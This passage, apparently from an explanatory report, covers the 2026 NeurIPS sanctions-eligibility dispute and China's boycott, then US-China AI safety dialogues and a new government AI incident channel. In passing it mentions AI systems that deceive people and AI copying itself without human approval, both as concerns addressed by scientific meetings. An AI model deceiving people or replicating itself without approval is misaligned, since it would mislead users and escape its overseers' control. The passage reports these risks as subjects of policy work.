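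Researchers outside China objected too. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, refused to review papers, though she had no connection to any institution on the lists. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, called the original policy "pointless and self-destructive" in The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026). Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that two Tencent researchers turned down senior roles at the conference.

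The organisers first defended the rule as a legal requirement, but reversed it on 27 March, hours after CAST's statement. NeurIPS (2026) apologised, explaining that the link covered far more restrictions than the foundation had to follow, and blamed the error on a miscommunication with its lawyers. In the revised handbook, the organisers barred only institutions on the SDN list and said they would consider papers from everyone else.

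The timing suggests that the boycott hastened the reversal, but the explanation is also plausible. The conference had applied a narrower rule for years and had nothing to gain from excluding Huawei.

No official had ordered NeurIPS to ban these companies, and the foundation did more than the law required. Some American scientists similarly gave up legal collaborations because they feared making a mistake on a form. The public university professor told The Wire China that "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side".

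### After the reversal

The correction still excluded some Chinese institutions. Tang counts about 873 Chinese entities on the SDN list, though probably few of them do AI research. The correction also did not settle whether reviewing a paper is a "service" under sanctions law, a question no court has directly decided.

Similar disputes have ended when the government clarified its rules. In 2004 the Treasury dropped a requirement that journals get permission to edit papers from countries under embargo. In 2019 the engineering association IEEE barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers, then lifted the ban after the Commerce Department explained that its export controls did not cover peer review. The Treasury had issued no such clarification for NeurIPS when *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* was published, so the new policy depended on how the foundation's lawyers read the law.

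A later version of the NeurIPS handbook cut its eligibility section to one line referring readers to "U.S. State Department Guidelines". The Treasury, not the State Department, keeps the SDN list, so an author at a Chinese company could easily be unsure which rules apply.

CAST kept its measures in place after the apology. Before the May deadline for papers, a researcher at a Chinese university told The Wire China that he was still unsure whether to submit. Another Chinese scientist, who had helped oversee reviewing at earlier conferences, said many of his peers had decided against it. They feared that people in China would consider a NeurIPS paper "politically incorrect" and that publishing one would harm their careers. CAST and other national bodies had also asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make those conferences more competitive.

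These interviews cannot show how many people stayed away, but submissions to another conference suggest that official disapproval has a limited effect. The China Computer Federation had downgraded IJCAI, a general AI conference, from its top category to the second. Chinese researchers still submitted more than 4,000 papers in 2026, over 60% of the total, according to Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* (2026). But a lower grade is a much weaker signal than a call for a boycott, so NeurIPS may have lost more Chinese researchers.

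Chinese researchers continued to take part in other shared venues. Ling reported in the South China Morning Post that Chinese universities took the top four places by number of accepted papers at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, held in Rio de Janeiro in April 2026. The researchers had submitted those papers before the NeurIPS dispute began.

Some critics suggested moving the NeurIPS Foundation out of American jurisdiction. The conference itself already meets abroad, and its 2026 edition opens in Sydney on 6 December, with smaller gatherings in Atlanta and Paris. But holding a conference abroad doesn't guarantee that Chinese researchers can attend. When IJCAI met in Bremen, 669 people from China registered, more than from any other country, but Leiphone's reporter saw far fewer in the halls. An Bo, one of the organisers, attributed much of the gap to visa refusals at the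 German consulate in Guangzhou, which had nothing to do with American policy.

### Talks that began after 2018

The longest-running series of talks on AI between American and Chinese experts began in October 2019, 11 months after Sessions announced the China Initiative. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have since held 12 rounds, with nearly 40 experts taking part. The talks continued through the pandemic, the trade war and two changes of American president, according to Yaqi Li's China Focus essay. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, both private, paid for them.

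The dialogue's main product is the joint glossary of AI terms, which Brookings and Tsinghua published in August 2024 and last updated in January 2026. It gives American and Chinese definitions of the same national security terms side by side, without trying to merge them. This can reveal differences in meaning before the two governments sign an agreement. If both promised to limit an AI system's "autonomous capability" but meant different things by it, each might later accuse the other of cheating.

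The International Dialogues on AI Safety are more technical. The Safe AI Forum, an American organisation, has held five meetings since October 2023, at Ditchley Park in England and in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. The Shanghai meeting, in July 2025, dealt with AI systems that deceive people. Participants included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize.

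Participants at the Beijing meeting in March 2024 agreed on five "red lines" that AI should not cross, including AI systems copying themselves without human approval and the use of AI to develop weapons. Li thinks such statements carry authority because the scientists who sign them also advise their governments, but he gives no example of either government adopting a red line as law or policy.

None of the five meetings took place in the United States, so Chinese participants needed no American visa. The organisers may have had many reasons for meeting elsewhere. The Safe AI Forum also met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai in March 2026 to compare the two countries' rules for the most advanced AI.

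Concordia AI, a social enterprise registered in Beijing, connects Chinese and foreign researchers between such meetings. Its founder, Brian Tse, was previously affiliated with Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. Concordia and the Carnegie Endowment produced a 2024 paper on how scientists from different countries could assess AI's risks together. A 2025 paper, also with an Oxford research group, considered AI safety as a global public good, which benefits every country no matter who pays for it. Concordia ran the AI safety forum at Shanghai's World AI Conference in 2024 and 2025, and was the conference's official adviser on AI governance in 2025. These roles give it an audience in China that a foreign organisation would struggle to reach. Li does not say who funds it.

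The Singapore Consensus came from a conference that Singapore's government hosted in April 2025. Singapore was acceptable to both Washington and Beijing as a host. The document sets out priorities for research on AI safety, and 88 people from 11 countries, including Chinese researchers, signed it. The list could help funders choose projects, but prohibitions would be much harder to agree on than research priorities. Signing the document also involves less collaboration than writing a joint paper, because the signatories don't have to work together.

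Private money helps explain why these talks survived. Li names Open Philanthropy, Berggruen and Minderoo among the foundations that pay for most of the American side. An expert whose travel a foundation covers has no federal grant at stake in the meeting itself, so the fear that discouraged many university scientists applies less. Climate cooperation relied on leaders and their envoys and shrank when they lost interest, whereas the AI talks never had their support.

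### Did either government use them?

Independence from government helped the talks survive but limited their influence. Li considers the glossary more precise than any list of AI terms the US government has produced, but American standards officials still have no way to adopt it. A Chinese network of AI safety researchers, launched in February 2025, includes two research bodies with direct ties to the government, though that does not show that officials act on what Chinese experts have learned abroad.

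The governments have since started talking about AI themselves. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives no further details of either. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the summit as a whole brought no major breakthrough, though some experts thought working groups could stop problems from escalating.

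The agreement resembles what the researchers had been asking for, but that doesn't show that they influenced it. Neither report mentions their talks, and both leaders had other reasons to want calmer relations, including a trade truce. The researchers' work could still be useful, because an incident channel works only if both sides know what to report, and experts who have spent years comparing definitions could help decide that.

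### Can a few dialogues replace thousands of ties?

Supporters can argue that the talks more than replaced what was lost. The fall in joint research probably prevented few papers on safety. In the following years, some of the best-known AI scientists from both countries met repeatedly to discuss catastrophic risks and published joint statements. Like the Pugwash conferences, these talks brought people together because of a danger.

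The opposite view is that a few senior people cannot substitute for a whole field. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue involves nearly 40 experts, and 88 people from 11 countries signed the Singapore Consensus. Even with no overlap, the two groups would total fewer than 130 people, compared with more than 10,000 joint AI papers in 2021 alone. The groups probably do overlap. The organisers are also connected, since Tse and Safe AI Forum co-founder Fynn Heide both spent time at the same Oxford centre. Li sees such personal connections as a source of strength, because people can stay in touch if one channel closes. They also mean that much of this contact depends on a handful of people.

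Senior scientists may not know enough about the most advanced systems, because companies now build most of them. Many of DeepSeek's researchers seem to have spent their whole careers in China. If one of them noticed a model behaving dangerously, a statement signed by famous professors would not give them an American colleague to ask. Years of joint research might have, but the company would still have had to allow the conversation.

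The new talks have so far probably added more contact on AI risk than the crackdown removed, because there was so little to begin with. But they have not replaced the wider network through which thousands of less prominent researchers knew someone in the other country. Some of that network is still shrinking. The Quincy Institute found that joint papers on advanced neural network applications fell by 54% over ten years. Part of that fall may only reflect researchers moving to newer topics, since there was no similar fall in broader counts of joint AI papers up to 2021.

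Organisers of the talks may also find it harder to recruit participants in future. Many mid-career researchers who know both countries' laboratories got to know them when it was easier to study abroad and exchange visits. If fewer Chinese students go to American universities and fewer Americans visit Chinese ones, organisers will have fewer such people to invite in ten or 20 years.

New American rules could affect the talks sooner. If the NSF's planned ban on work with listed Chinese institutions covers joint reports on AI risk, an American professor may have to choose between an NSF grant and the talks, even when a private foundation pays for the trip.
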